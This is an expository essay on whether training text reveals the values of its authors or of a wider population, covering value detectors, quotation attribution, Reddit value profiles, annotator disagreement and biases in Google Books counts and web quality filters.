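# Whether training text shows the values of its authors or of a population

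## Whose values a sentence of text can show

Value learning is the part of AI research that tries to give machines usable information about what people want, approve of and object to. People can supply that information directly, by answering questions or choosing between options. Much more of it is in writing, such as novels, news reports, party manifestos, product reviews and forum posts. Text is cheap and plentiful, but it is harder to match to people than survey answers are. Each survey answer comes from one person, and the pollster knows how many people answered. A sentence on a web page may state the view of its writer, of somebody the writer quotes, or of nobody at all, and the same writer may have produced ten thousand other sentences or none.

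Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, wants machines to start out uncertain about human preferences and to learn them from human behaviour, which includes writing. In an interview for the 80,000 Hours podcast, *Stuart Russell on the flaws that make today’s AI architecture unsafe* (Wiblin and Harris 2020), he said that a machine can learn from books about the preferences of individuals and of humans in general. He gave the example of novels, in which readers see characters make choices and sometimes learn their motives. A machine could use such reading to build a general prior, an estimate of preferences that it holds before it knows anything about the particular person it serves. It would then refine that estimate as it learned, for example, that the person is a vegan or voted for Donald Trump.

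The same text can be good evidence of an individual's values but useless as evidence of the values of people in general, or the reverse. A thousand letters by one man may settle what he thinks of fox hunting but not what his country thinks. A thousand unsigned letters, one from each of a thousand randomly chosen households, could show the country's opinion but not that of any identifiable person. Inferences about an individual depend on attributing each statement to the right person, while inferences about a country depend on who wrote, who did not, and how much each person wrote. Novels are harder to use for either purpose because their characters are invented. A character's choices show what the novelist could imagine or thought readers would believe, so they are only indirect evidence of anyone's actual preferences.

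### Author, speaker, endorsement

In an invented example, a local newspaper reports that the mayor said order in the streets comes before everything else. A text's *author* is the person who wrote it, here a reporter. The *speaker* is the person whose words or views the text reports, here the mayor. *Endorsement* means stating a view as one's own, rather than quoting, describing or denying it. The mayor endorses the priority of order, while the reporter endorses only the claim that she said this. *Attribution* means assigning a view to the person or group that holds it.

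Even in this easy case, the line doesn't show whether the reporter agrees with the mayor, or whether the mayor is giving her own view or reciting her party's position. It is also only weak evidence about the readers, since it shows only that an editor thought they would want to know.

Questions about a whole population require two more terms. The *population share* of a view is the fraction of people in a defined population who hold it, with each person counted once. The *text share* is the fraction of the text on a question that expresses the view, however few people wrote it. The population must be defined because a corpus might be a fair guide to the views of one newspaper's subscribers but a bad guide to those of all adults in Japan.

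### Three kinds of model, and what each one counts

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word), given the tokens before it. Developers train it by running documents through it and adjusting its parameters so that the tokens that really came next receive higher probability. The quantity they minimise, called the loss, is

loss = − Σ over documents Σ over positions log p(token | tokens before it)

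In *Token Weighting for Long-Range Language Modeling*, Helm, Daheim and Gurevych (2025) write the training loss as a sum over tokens with a weight on each term, and note that in most training every weight is 1. They add that, with unlimited data, uniform weights make the distribution that generated the text the optimum. An ideal language model would therefore reproduce how often things get written. Each person contributes one term to the sum for every token they wrote, so people who wrote nothing contribute none.

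In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) describe every step by which text reaches their open model. A program randomly picks the source of each document (web, code, mathematics), with probabilities derived from each source's share of tokens. It then joins the documents end to end, with a separator token after each, and cuts the stream into windows of 4,097 tokens. The resulting text includes an author's name only if the original document did.

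When developers depart from raw counts of text, they do so to improve the model, not to represent people more evenly. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes how sampling collections in proportion to size gave a Japanese model a mixture of 91.1% English and 3.5% Japanese. The developers then looked for better weights by training small models on different mixtures and comparing their scores on Japanese tasks. *K2-V2* (2025) uses the number of copies of a document as an indirect sign of quality, so a document with two to five duplicates gets a weight of 3 and one with more than a thousand gets 10. That may well be good engineering, but it amplifies whatever other people chose to repost. Counting every document equally would not help much either. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to the later, reinforcement-learning stage of training, explains that averaging over all tokens lets long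 sequences dominate a batch, and that averaging within each sequence first removes that advantage. The same change in ordinary training would stop one long book from outweighing a short post, but a person with a thousand posts would still count a thousand times.

A value detector is a classifier that labels which human values a piece of text expresses. Most recent ones use a list by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, whose refined theory distinguishes 19 basic values, including societal security, humility and hedonism. The detectors learn from labels assigned by human readers. For an early dataset, described in *The Touché23-ValueEval Dataset for Identifying Human Values behind Arguments*, Mirzakhmedova, Kiesel and colleagues (2023) had three crowdworkers judge each of 9,324 arguments against 54 values. A later collection of sentences from news articles and manifestos is now the usual training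 material. Yeste and Rosso (2026), in *Beyond Independent Labels*, trained a mid-sized language model on 44,758 of these sentences to give 19 yes-or-no answers for each. Annotators had also marked whether a sentence presents the value as attained or constrained, but Yeste and Rosso merged the two because they were studying only whether a value was present. A sentence celebrating safe streets and one lamenting unsafe streets therefore both count as "security". The 19 answers also don't record who holds the value. A "yes" for societal security would be correct for the mayor's line, and equally correct if the reporter had written the same words in an editorial.

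To train a preference model, also called a reward model, developers show a person two outputs, usually two answers to the same request, and record which one the person prefers. They then train the model to give the preferred output the higher score. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) lists reinforcement learning from such models among the processes that turn a text predictor into an assistant. The relevant values are those of the raters, who need not have written any part of either output. Unless the developers correct for it, a rater who makes a thousand comparisons counts a thousand times as much as one who makes a single comparison. A choice between two answers about abortion may reflect which was clearer or more polite, so it is weak evidence of what the rater thinks about abortion.

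### Text share against population share

A little arithmetic shows how far apart counting text and counting people can drift. Number the people in a population from 1 to N. Let w_a be author a's share of all the text on some question, so that the weights add up to 1, and let v_a be 1 if a holds the view and 0 otherwise. Then

text share = Σ w_a v_a

population share = (1/N) Σ v_a

People who write nothing have a weight of zero. They belong to the population share and are absent from the text share.

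Suppose one person in a population of 100 writes half of all the text, and the other 99 each write an equal share of the rest. The prolific author holds a certain view, and so do 20 of the others, so 21% of the population holds it. Each of those 20 writes about 0.5% of the text, or about 10% together. With the prolific author's half, about 60% of the text comes from people who hold the view. A minority view in the population is then a majority view in the text, even though every author was sincere and nobody made a copying error.

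The text share minus the population share is Σ (w_a − 1/N) v_a, which is N times the covariance between each person's share of the text and whether they hold the view. The difference is zero if people who hold the view write as much on average as those who don't. If they write more, the text overstates how common the view is. If only the prolific author changes sides, the population share falls by one percentage point, to 20%, while the text share falls from 60% to 10%.

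The effective number of authors, which is 1 divided by the sum of the squared weights, measures that instability. With 100 equally weighted authors, it is 100. In the example, the sum is 0.5² + 99 × (0.5/99)², or about 0.2525, so the effective number is about 4. If each author's view is an independent draw with a 21% chance of being "yes", the text share varies around 21% as widely as the result of a poll of four people would, with a standard deviation of about 20 percentage points. For a poll of 100, the standard deviation would be about 4 points. A corpus can therefore mislead even when prolific authors are no more or less likely to hold the view. Collecting more text from the same authors in the same proportions does not help, because the weights do not change.

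The formula also assumes that authors write only what they endorse, which makes text look like better evidence of their values than it is. A reporter who privately opposes the mayor but covers her speeches every week increases the share of text expressing a view he rejects. For him, v_a would have to be redefined as the fraction of his text that expresses the view, which reflects his job rather than his values.

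The arithmetic shows that a model can fit the text well without reflecting the population. It doesn't prove that a particular trained model answers questions in proportion to text share, because later training changes the answers. Researchers have to compare the model's answers with survey results to find out whether it does.

### What a model can infer about the writer

A language model matches the voice of the text it is given rather than using one average voice. Given the opening of a sermon, it continues the sermon, and given the opening of an angry review, it continues the complaint. Building on this, Andreas (2022) claims in *Language Models as Agent Models* that models predicting the next word sometimes form approximate, partial representations of the beliefs, desires and intentions of the agent who produced the context, and of other agents mentioned in it. He also claims that these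 representations influence what the model generates, much as a person's intentions influence what the person says.

A predictor that keeps track of what sort of person is writing will do better on the next sentence. Somebody who has just written that rutabagas are sentient, for example, probably holds other unusual beliefs. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) makes the same point about personas, which it defines as the latent characteristics (traits, values, style) that persist across one person's documents. Because these characteristics persist, inferring them makes the person's text easier to predict.

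Andreas first tested the idea on a toy encyclopedia with three types of author: A-types believe one set of propositions, B-types believe another, and O-types believe everything in both sets, including the contradictions. Each article has a single author and lists ten propositions that the author believes. Andreas generated 10,000 articles and trained a small network on them without any information about who wrote each one. A linear classifier applied to the network's internal state at the fifth token of an article identified the author's type 98% of the time. When started from the average state for A-type articles, the network produced A-type propositions 89% of the time. The encyclopedia contradicts itself, and Andreas writes that we should not expect a model of such a corpus, as a whole, to encode a belief about any given proposition, since beliefs exist only for the individual agents that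 the model represents in context.

Andreas's evidence from real models is older and patchier. In one experiment he reviews, by Radford and colleagues, a network trained on 82 million Amazon reviews had a single neuron that tracked whether a reviewer was pleased with 92% accuracy, though the network had never received the star ratings. In another, a language model answered about 38% of trick questions truthfully. That rose to 58% when the prompt attributed the answers to a careful "Professor Smith", and fell below 20% when the prompt contained conspiracy theories. Andreas also gives an example in which GPT-3 separates a character's beliefs from the author's. Asked to continue a story about Pat, who has never seen objects fall in a vacuum, the model wrote that Pat expects the bowling ball to land before the leaf, and then that Pat is wrong. He presents these results as evidence of only limited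 aspects of belief and intention, and all of them are in English.

Later work has mostly strengthened the case that authors, or at least types of author, can be detected in text. Stropkay, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Stylometric Application of Large Language Models*, trained separate small models from scratch on the books of eight writers. Each model predicted unseen text by its own writer better than text by the others, which is good evidence that a person's writing is distinctive, though more in style than in values. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) searched the internal activity of much larger models for directions that correspond to character traits. In Olmo 3, an open model, these directions were present within the first 0.22% of pretraining, and they remained largely effective for steering the finished assistant.

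A model that can represent every author has not necessarily learned how common each type of author is in the population. In the toy encyclopedia, Andreas used equal numbers of A-, B- and O-type authors and made all the articles the same length, so each type's share of the text matched its share of the population. The trained network's own samples came out 31% A, 33% B and 36% O, close to both. Suppose instead that each A-type wrote three articles for every one written by each B-type or O-type. A-types would still be one-third of the population, but they would write 60% of the text, and training would push the model toward 60%. The classifier might still identify an author's type as well as before. Andreas's argument concerns only how well a model can tell authors apart, not how heavily it weights them.

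Andreas's general account has the same feature. Agents drawn from a population form intentions and produce utterances, and the language model is a smoothed version of the resulting distribution of utterances. "Population" here must mean the mixture of agents who produced the text, with one draw per utterance. People therefore count in proportion to how many utterances they produce, and those who produce none are left out, which Andreas does not deny.

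Naming a group in a prompt only partly solves the weighting problem. If a user asks a model to answer as a nurse from Ohio, the rest of the corpus has less influence, but Ohio nurses who write a lot and people who write about Ohio nurses are still overrepresented. Models can also pick up traits from fictional characters, which the person who wrote the story may not share. *Story Imprinting* (2026) trained models further on third-person stories about human characters and found that the characters' traits could pass to the assistant.

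### Four mistakes

Four mistakes recur when people or programs infer values from text. One is to mistake the speaker for the author. For example, when a newspaper quotes a mayor, a program may correctly label the quote as showing a concern for order but wrongly attribute that concern to the newspaper.

Another mistake is to assume that the author or authors represent the population, such as by concluding from the 60% in the example that most of the hundred people agree.

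Readers can mistake copies of a text for statements by separate people, and this error is hard to see from the text alone. If forty newspapers print one agency report, a reader sees forty bylines or mastheads, but the agency did the reporting only once. The newspapers are not *independent sources*, meaning sources that formed or gathered their statements separately, so that one does not derive from another. Treating them as independent inflates the effective number of authors from one to forty.

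The last mistake is the reverse, inferring what an individual thinks from the average of the group. It is known as the *ecological fallacy*. Even with the correct figure of 21%, we can't tell what any one of the hundred people believes. A machine that starts from Russell's general prior can make this error if it does not go on to learn about the particular person it is dealing with.

One of these mistakes can also lead to the next. Suppose the mayor makes one statement in favour of order and forty newspapers print it. A detector counts all forty newspapers as favouring order, and an analyst concludes that the public wants order. An assistant then assumes that a user wants order, even though the user has never mentioned the subject.

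## Detecting values in news, quotations and posts

A news story might contain the line, "The minister said most farmers think the ban is unfair." A value detector with a label for fairness would probably apply that label. The value could belong to the reporter, the minister or the farmers. The reporter is the author, while the minister and the farmers both count as speakers because the reporter relays the minister's words and the farmers' views.

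The case for attributing the objection to the reporter is the weakest, since she asserts only that the minister said this. A model that made this attribution would predict that she would object to similar bans. If it treated every quotation she filed this way, its profile of her would describe the people she covers.

The minister's statement that farmers object to the ban doesn't show that he objects to it. He may have introduced the ban himself, and he may go on to defend it. A model that attributes the farmers' objection to him might wrongly predict that he will vote for repeal.

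Most readers would attribute the objection to the farmers, and this reading commits a model to more than the others do. "Most farmers" describes a share of a population, but it is unclear whether that population is every farmer in the country or only those who came to a meeting. The evidence is also second-hand, so its strength depends on the minister. Suppose a model starts from even odds that most farmers object. A minister who brought in the ban might admit to widespread objections 60% of the time when they exist, and invent them 10% of the time when they don't. The model should then raise its probability to 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.1), or about 86%. A minister campaigning against the ban might make the claim 90% of the time when it is true and 70% of the time when it is false. The same sentence from that minister should raise the probability only to about 56%.

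Even the value attributed to the farmers may be wrong, because "unfair" could be the minister's word or the reporter's. Without quotation marks, a reader can't tell whose it is. If the farmers said that the ban would ruin them, they were talking about their security, and the minister or the reporter turned that into a complaint about justice.

### Who said it, and who is said to think it

Quotation attribution is the task of finding who said a quoted passage. A program first marks where the passage starts and ends. This is simple when the reporter used quotation marks and harder when she paraphrased, because the program then has to determine where the reported words stop. Next it looks for a cue, usually a verb such as "said" or a phrase such as "according to", and the noun phrase that goes with it. Finally it identifies the person that noun phrase refers to, so that "the minister", "he"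 and a surname three paragraphs earlier are all linked to the same person. The usual score is the share of quotations that the program matches to the right person.

In the invented sentence, the speaker is the minister and the span is "most farmers think the ban is unfair". Identifying them prevents a detector from attributing the fairness value to the reporter, but a detector that assigns the whole span to the minister still fails to attribute the value to the farmers.

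Annotators of nested sources go further. They write down a chain of people for each statement or attitude in a sentence:

author: the minister said something

author, minister: most farmers think something

author, minister, farmers: the ban is unfair

The attitude belongs to the last person or group named in the chain, and everyone before that only reports it, unless the wording shows otherwise. If the reporter had written that the minister "admitted" it, she would have presented the farmers' objection as a fact, whereas with "claimed" she would not have vouched for it. Mistakes accumulate along a chain, so a program that gets each link right 90% of the time, with independent errors, would correctly identify both the minister and the farmers only about 81% of the time.

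A language model can produce something close to these chains in one pass. Friedman, Benkler and colleagues (2024), in *Bottom-Up and Top-Down Analysis of Values, Agendas, and Observations*, had three annotators write out the themes in 512 paragraphs from news, academic journals, social media and interviews. They then trained two small models on 480 of these paragraphs to do the same. Each theme is an observation, an evaluation or an agenda (a statement of what should happen), and has one holder, either the author or somebody mentioned in the text. A correct output for the minister's sentence might be "the ban is unfair", an evaluation by farmers, and "most farmers think the ban is unfair", an observation by the minister. Because each theme has only one holder, the output doesn't show that the farmers' view reached the reader through the minister.

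Two judges rated the themes for the remaining 32 paragraphs on completeness, concision and quality, without knowing whether a person or a machine had produced them. The trained models scored about as well as the human annotators, though one annotator did better on some measures. Friedman and colleagues do not report how often the holder was correctly identified, which anyone using the method for attribution would need to know.

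People also struggle to decide whose values to tag when nobody settles the question in advance. The University of Helsinki's *Agree to Disagree* describes an annotation exercise in which annotators disagreed partly about who holds a value and whether to tag only the values that the speaker expresses.

### Beliefs without their holders

Some researchers specifically want to find the views of farmers or consumers as observers report them. *Annotating and Training for Population Subjective Views* (Alexeeva, Hyland and colleagues, 2023) presents a dataset for finding such views, which can affect how people behave. One example sentence describes consumers who associate lower prices with lower quality and so tend to stay loyal to what they prefer when prices rise. Many of the other examples concern rice growing.

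In defining the task, Alexeeva and colleagues distinguish a belief that the author states ("We here in Germany think") from one that the author reports ("they think"). They also distinguish beliefs that people actually hold from hypothetical ones. Their trained model outputs only whether a sentence contains a belief, so it makes neither distinction. The correct output is yes for the minister's sentence and would also be yes for a sentence about one farmer's belief. The output therefore doesn't show whether a belief belongs to a person or a group, although the task definition covers both.

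Crowdworkers labelled the training sentences, and the research team checked their work. A domain expert and the team labelled the test sentences. They could not decide how to label some examples. In a sentence about farmers who apply urea, "saying that leaf color becomes healthy", it is hard to decide whether the farmers are expressing a belief or describing what they have seen.

The model relies on trigger words such as "considered" and "believe", and makes mistakes when those words have another meaning. It also tends to miss beliefs in long sentences, in sentences with modal verbs, and in the first person. The first-person bias means it would do worse on letters from farmers than on a consultant's account of their views, though the letters are better evidence of those views.

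### What ValueEval'24 records

Most current detectors learn from a collection of news and manifesto sentences from ValueEval'24, a competition described in Touché's *Human Value Detection 2024* (2024). The collection contains 74,231 sentences from 2,648 texts in nine languages. Scharfbillig, Reitis-Münstermann and colleagues (2026) explain in *ValuesML* how 66 annotators, all with research experience in human or cultural values, labelled the sentences.

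An annotator highlights a span that expresses a value, picks one or more of the 19 values, and marks each as attained, constrained or undecided. The steps don't include deciding whose value it is. Under the guidelines, if several values are plausible, the annotator should prefer the one the text expresses most directly and explicitly.

The released files also have no columns for the speaker, the author, or whether the author endorses the value. One file holds a text number, a sentence number and the sentence. The other holds the same two numbers and 38 columns, an "attained" and a "constrained" column for each value. The minister's sentence would most likely get a 1 under "universalism: concern, constrained", the label for justice and equal treatment under threat.

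Under the definitions, the annotator records to whom a value refers, meaning who would benefit, not who cares about it. A sentence about one's own health counts as personal security, and a sentence about the safety of a whole society or social group counts as societal security.

The document identifiers in the corpus supply a little of what is missing, because they show whether a text is a news article or a manifesto. A manifesto states its party's own positions, so attributing its values to the party is usually safe, apart from passages about opponents. But only 9.9% of the sentences come from manifestos. The rest come from news articles, which often report what other people have said. A tutorial from GESIS, a German social-science institute, suggests measuring which values matter to a group by counting them in the group's manifestos and opinion pieces. For news articles, it suggests only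 comparing which values the media of different countries associate with a topic, which does not require the journalists to hold those values.

The frequencies in this corpus also do not represent news in general, because the coordinators chose up to 300 articles per language that looked rich in values. Scharfbillig and colleagues defend this choice by citing cost, since earlier work suggests that only about a third of naturally occurring texts contain identifiable values. They do not claim that the sample is representative.

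Expert annotators also often disagreed about the labels. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce, was 0.486 for the 19 values and 0.546 when the researchers merged them into ten, both below a common minimum of 0.667. These figures cover only spans that two annotators had both marked, with at least half the words in common, so they leave out cases where one annotator saw a value and the other saw none. Curators then resolved the disagreements, so the released labels make it look as if the annotators agreed more than they did.

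### How well the detectors do

Researchers usually score detectors with F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of assigned labels that are correct) and recall (the share of correct labels that the detector finds). Macro-F1 averages F1 over the values, so a rare value such as humility counts as much as a common one. The best entry on Touché's leaderboard, a large multilingual model, reached a macro-F1 of 0.39, compared with 0.24 for a basic model and 0.06 for random guessing. Its F1 was 0.63 on protecting nature and 0.00 on humility.

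Yeste and Rosso (2026), in *Human Values in a Single Sentence*, used the English translation of the corpus and only what fits on one consumer graphics card. Their standard model scored 0.282 when it assigned every value it gave a probability of at least 0.5. Rare values seldom reach that cut-off. Choosing a better one on separate validation data raised the score to 0.315, and combining several models raised it to 0.332. Language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters did worse than the combined system.

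They also trained a model to detect whether a sentence expresses any value, and it reached an F1 of about 0.73. About half the test sentences express some value, so a program that always answered yes would have a precision of 0.51 and a recall of 1, for an F1 of 0.67.

The labels don't record who holds a value, so training does not reward the detectors for tracking who is speaking. Yeste and Rosso tried adding up to two preceding sentences and the values found in them, which could in principle help a model follow a long quotation. Macro-F1 rose by 0.002, which they could not distinguish from random variation between training runs.

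Translation may hide further clues. Only about 14% of the sentences were originally in English, while 37% come from Turkish, German or Bulgarian, which can mark reported speech on the verb. An English translation may drop that marking.

In *Event-Centric Human Value Understanding in News-Domain Texts*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) list seven earlier value datasets, published between 2022 and 2025, none of which identifies an actor. To add this information, they divided 2,865 English news articles into events, identified about four actors per article, and attached each value label to an event-actor pair. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model they tested by prompting alone, scored 47.05 out of 100 on micro-F1, which pools all the labels instead of averaging over values. Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, scored 12.97 when prompted and 55.26 after training on their data.

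The task behind these scores leaves out the hardest part of the minister's sentence, which is identifying whose values to look for. The model receives the actor's name along with the text, so it only has to choose which values go with "farmers". If it assigns one of the minister's values to the farmers, micro-F1 counts this as an ordinary false label. Wang and colleagues measure separately how often a model reverses the direction of a value, but not how often it confuses two actors.

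Language models also produced most of their labels. Agreement among several models settled 46% of them, a second round of automatic checks settled another 45%, and people settled the remaining 9%. Human auditors gave a sample of the value labels about 84 out of 100 for correctness. Some of the improvement from training may therefore come from learning the labelling models' tendencies. The task also covers more than the values an actor endorses. A value can attach to an actor because of what they do, what constrains them or what happens to them. Farmers who lose income under the ban could get a "security" label without having said anything about it.

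### From comments to a person's profile

Values look easier to attribute in forum comments than in news, because the person posting is usually the one speaking. Van der Meer, Jonker and colleagues (2023) relied on this in *Do Differences in Values Influence Disagreements in Online Discussions?* to estimate the values of individual Reddit users. They started with an existing dataset of paired posts from five forums, on Brexit, climate, Black Lives Matter, the Democrats and the Republicans. Crowdworkers had marked whether the second post in each pair agreed with the first. The researchers collected up to 1,000 recent posts by each user they could still find. After removing entertainment forums, small forums and non-English posts, they had 11.4 million comments from 19,000 people.

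Their detector gives a yes or no for each of ten of Schwartz's values. They ran it over every comment, counted each user's yeses for each value, and divided each count by the user's total yeses. If 30 of a user's 100 yeses are for security, then security gets 0.3. They assumed that the more people care about a value, the more often they mention it.

To measure how similar two users were, Van der Meer and colleagues ranked each user's values and counted the pairs of values that the two rankings put in opposite order. Ten values make 45 pairs, so if the rankings differ on 9 pairs, the users' similarity is 1 − (2 × 9)/45, or 0.6. They also used three other measures of similarity and set various minimum numbers of value mentions per user.

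Van der Meer and colleagues ran 100 tests of whether users who disagree have less similar value profiles than users who agree. Most favoured no difference. Six gave a Bayes factor above 3, which means that the data were more than three times as probable if there is such a difference as if there is none. Five of the six came from the BLM forum, where the highest factor was 17.5. These five tests draw on the same forum's users, so they are not independent evidence. The sixth, from the Brexit forum, rests on few profiles, and the researchers warn that it may be unreliable.

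They suggest that the link shows up in the BLM forum because its users' values are the most diverse. The forum does have the highest average on the ranking measure, 0.343, but under the formula they give, a higher number means more similar profiles. Either they computed the figure differently, as a distance, or the forum's users have the most similar profiles, which contradicts the explanation.

The profiles were only weakly validated. The detector's F1 of 0.79 was measured on written scenarios and arguments, not on Reddit comments. Values that are neighbours in Schwartz's theory, such as achievement and power, tended to lie close together in the profiles, which is mildly reassuring. In a second experiment, 26 paid participants filled in a standard value questionnaire and judged 22 items from the forums. Van der Meer and colleagues compared each participant's questionnaire with the estimated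 profile of the Reddit user. Most of these tests were inconclusive, and two favoured a link. The researchers did not compare any Reddit user's estimated profile with that user's own questionnaire, which would show whether the method works, but they hope somebody will build a dataset that allows it.

The detector also doesn't distinguish support for a value from opposition to it. One of its training sets marked whether a scenario supports or opposes a value, but van der Meer and colleagues merged the two labels, as Yeste and Rosso did with "attained" and "constrained". A user who attacks tradition every week therefore gets a profile that scores high on tradition, and so might one who keeps describing other people's traditions. *Whose Values?* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2024 study by Borenstein and colleagues, who trained their detectors to tell support from opposition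 and found a strongly negative stance towards conformity in forums for vegans and for opponents of the monarchy. A simple count of mentions could have made conformity look important to those users.

Friedman and colleagues warn that the values a machine extracts with their method are not necessarily the ones an author intended, and that nobody should attribute them to the author or use them to classify people. They call these values "plausible value implications" of the text. The warning is compatible with a model that names the author as the holder of some themes, because a paragraph can present a judgment as its author's own when the author is being ironic, arguing an assigned position or writing for an employer.

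Value profiles may still be useful despite this warning. Some errors will average out over hundreds of comments, but systematic errors, such as counting opposition as support, distort the profile of a prolific user just as much as that of a user with ten posts. Van der Meer and colleagues found that adding value profiles slightly improved a model's predictions of who would agree with whom. A summary of each user's vocabulary also helped, so the profiles may have worked by showing what people talk about.

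### What readers see in a post

The labels for all these detectors come from readers or from models used in place of readers. To measure how much this matters, Epstein and colleagues collected posts from the X feeds of 281 Americans, chosen to resemble the US population in age, ethnicity, gender and party. Another 1,079 Americans then rated 5,211 of the posts, 30 each, scoring from 0 to 6 how strongly each post expressed each of the 19 values.

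Every rater saw strong concern for the welfare of all people in the post "Not all disabilities are visible!", and none saw tradition. They disagreed about humility, with some reading the post as a reminder to be humble about what one can tell from looking at people, and others seeing that message much less strongly.

The average rank correlation between two people's ratings of the same post was 0.201, where 1 would mean that they put the 19 values in the same order and 0 that their orders were unrelated. A person's ratings correlated at 0.260 with the rounded average of the other raters' ratings. The raters had all completed training and a screening test, so unfamiliarity with the definitions is unlikely to explain most of the disagreement.

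The measure exaggerates the disagreement. If two raters each see one value in a post, but different ones, they agree that 17 of the 19 values are absent, yet their correlation is about −0.05. If neither sees any, they agree completely, but the post drops out of the calculation. On the original seven-point scale, the average rater was 1.1 points from the mean of the others, which is still a wide gap given that many of the ratings are zero.

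Some of the disagreement comes from the raters' own values. For 8 of the 19 values, including achievement, stimulation and both kinds of security, how strongly raters hold the value predicts how likely they are to see it in a post. Epstein and colleagues suggest that people may project their values onto what they read. A fairness label on the minister's sentence could therefore reflect the annotator's values.

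Posts can also include other people's words. When one post quoted or replied to another, raters saw both texts, joined by a word such as "QUOTED", and gave them a single set of ratings. A post that quotes a slogan to mock it would therefore get one set of ratings covering both the slogan and the mockery.

To predict an individual reader's ratings, Epstein and colleagues first trained GPT-4o on 600 posts whose ratings readers had largely agreed on. They also asked every reader 25 calibration questions, chosen from a smaller study because people's answers to them varied the most. For each value, another model combined GPT-4o's prediction with the reader's 25 answers.

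| Compared with one reader's ratings | Average rank correlation |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o without training | 0.165 |
| Another reader | 0.201 |
| Average of the other readers | 0.260 |
| GPT-4o trained on high-agreement posts | 0.294 |
| Per-reader model | 0.334 |

The correlation rose by 66%, from 0.201 to 0.334. Most of that gain, 0.093, came from training on posts with high agreement. Each reader's answers to the calibration questions added the other 0.040, a 14% improvement over the trained model. The gains were larger for men and for Republicans, whose ratings the shared model had presumably fitted less well.

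Epstein and colleagues are interested in how platforms rank posts, so it is reasonable for their model to predict how a reader perceives a post. The people who wrote the posts took no part in the study, and as the model improves, it reproduces the reader's perception more closely, including any tendency the reader has to find their own values in other people's words.

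## Published writing read as public opinion

Researchers who want to know what a whole society cared about often count words across millions of books instead of studying individual writers. The usual source is Google Books. Its first public data set, from 2009, covers more than 5 million books, most of them from university libraries, and includes 361 billion words of English. A second version followed in 2012. The files list how often each n-gram, a run of one to five words, occurs in the books of a given year. Anyone can plot the frequency of "duty" and "rights" from 1800 to 2000, and the two lines can look like a history of public values.

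Pechenick, Danforth and Dodds (2015), in *Characterizing the Google Books corpus*, point out that the corpus is like a library with one copy of each book. A novel with a million readers counts no more than a monograph with ten, unless reprints or new editions cause it to be included more than once. Authors who publish more therefore have more effect on word frequencies, whether or not anyone reads their work. A decline in a word's frequency also doesn't show that readers lost interest. For example, "Frodo" first appears in the English fiction data in the mid-1950s and mostly declines afterwards, though people may have kept reading Tolkien.

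### Lanny Budd and Hitler

To find the words that changed most between two decades, Pechenick and colleagues used the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a measure of how far apart two frequency distributions are. Let p_i be word i's share of all the words in the first decade, q_i its share in the second, and m_i the average of the two. Then

divergence = Σ ½ [ p_i log₂(p_i / m_i) + q_i log₂(q_i / m_i) ]

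The result is 0 bits if the two decades use every word equally often and 1 bit if they have no words in common. It is a sum over words, so words can be ranked by how much they contribute. A word that is new in the second decade contributes half its frequency in that decade. A slight change in a very common word can contribute as much. For example, a word that grew from 5% to 5.5% of all text would contribute about as much as a new word that occurs 170 times per million.

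In the second version of the English fiction data, the quotation mark contributes most to the difference between the 1930s and the 1940s, followed by "Lanny". Lanny Budd is the hero of 11 novels that Upton Sinclair published between 1940 and 1953. "Budd" ranks 11th and "Hitler" 13th, and for most of the war "Lanny" appears more often than "Hitler". "Lanny" even ranks in the top 60 in the full English data, which includes non-fiction. Its rank comes from one author's novels and would be the same if nobody had bought them.

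Prolific novelists are easy to spot in the corpus by their characters' names, but scientific publishing changed it more, and less visibly. In the full English data, the capitalised "Figure" of captions and cross-references overtook plain "figure" in the 1960s. The opening and closing parentheses contribute most to the difference between the 1950s and the 1980s, and the top 60 contributors include "percent", "data", "model" and the "al" of "et al." The first version of the fiction data contained so much medical writing that "patients" ranks 13th in the same comparison. Pechenick and colleagues found only the second version of the fiction data largely free of such text.

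In a well-known finding about collective memory, Michel and colleagues, who presented the corpus in *Science* in 2011, reported that mentions of any given year rise and then fade, and that mentions of more recent years fade faster. This could suggest that the culture forgets more quickly than it used to. The peaks for later years also grow higher in the full data but not in fiction, so Pechenick and colleagues attribute the growth to citations in scientific journals. They suspect that the faster fading also reflects how scientists cite each other's work.

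### What a word count can show

Despite these objections, word frequencies can show when a term entered print and when one spelling displaced another. *The Dynamics of Norm Change in the Cultural Evolution of Language* (2018) studies changes of that kind. As a sensible safeguard against the effect of the scientific texts, it compares results from before and after 1900, and it reports no significant difference. Of the changes it observes in American English, 71% date from before 1900. Frequencies also follow events. "Vietnam" rises between the 1940s and the 1960s, and "gay", "lesbian" and "AIDS" rise in fiction between the 1980s and the 1990s.

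The increases in these cases measure attention, and only that of people who publish. "Hitler" becomes more frequent in the 1940s, but a word count doesn't distinguish endorsement from denunciation. Google also removed information about individual books from the public files for copyright reasons, so an analyst can't tell whether a thousand uses of a phrase came from a thousand people or from one.

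Better data on readership would show what people read, but not necessarily what they believe. Suppose a library holds ten books of equal length. Nine argue for temperance and have 1,000 readers each, and the tenth mocks it and has 900,000. The temperance books make up 90% of the text but about 1% of the readings. Pechenick and colleagues would like to adjust frequencies for sales, library loans or pages read on a Kindle, though they expect this would be extremely difficult for Google. Even with that adjustment, the 1% would not measure support for temperance, because many of the 900,000 may have laughed at the book and still supported temperance.

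### Whose writing passes for good

Language models learn from an even narrower selection. Developers who collect text from the web usually run it through a *quality filter*, a program that scores each page and drops those with low scores. Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, rebuilt the filter that OpenAI had described for GPT-3, its 2020 language model. They trained a simple classifier on short word sequences to distinguish a random sample of the web from a set of preferred sources, which were Wikipedia, a collection of electronic books called Books3, and web pages that had done well on Reddit. The classifier was right 91.7% of the time, and its estimate that a document belongs with the preferred sources served as the quality score. A "high quality" document is therefore one that resembles books, encyclopedia entries or pages that Reddit users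 voted up.

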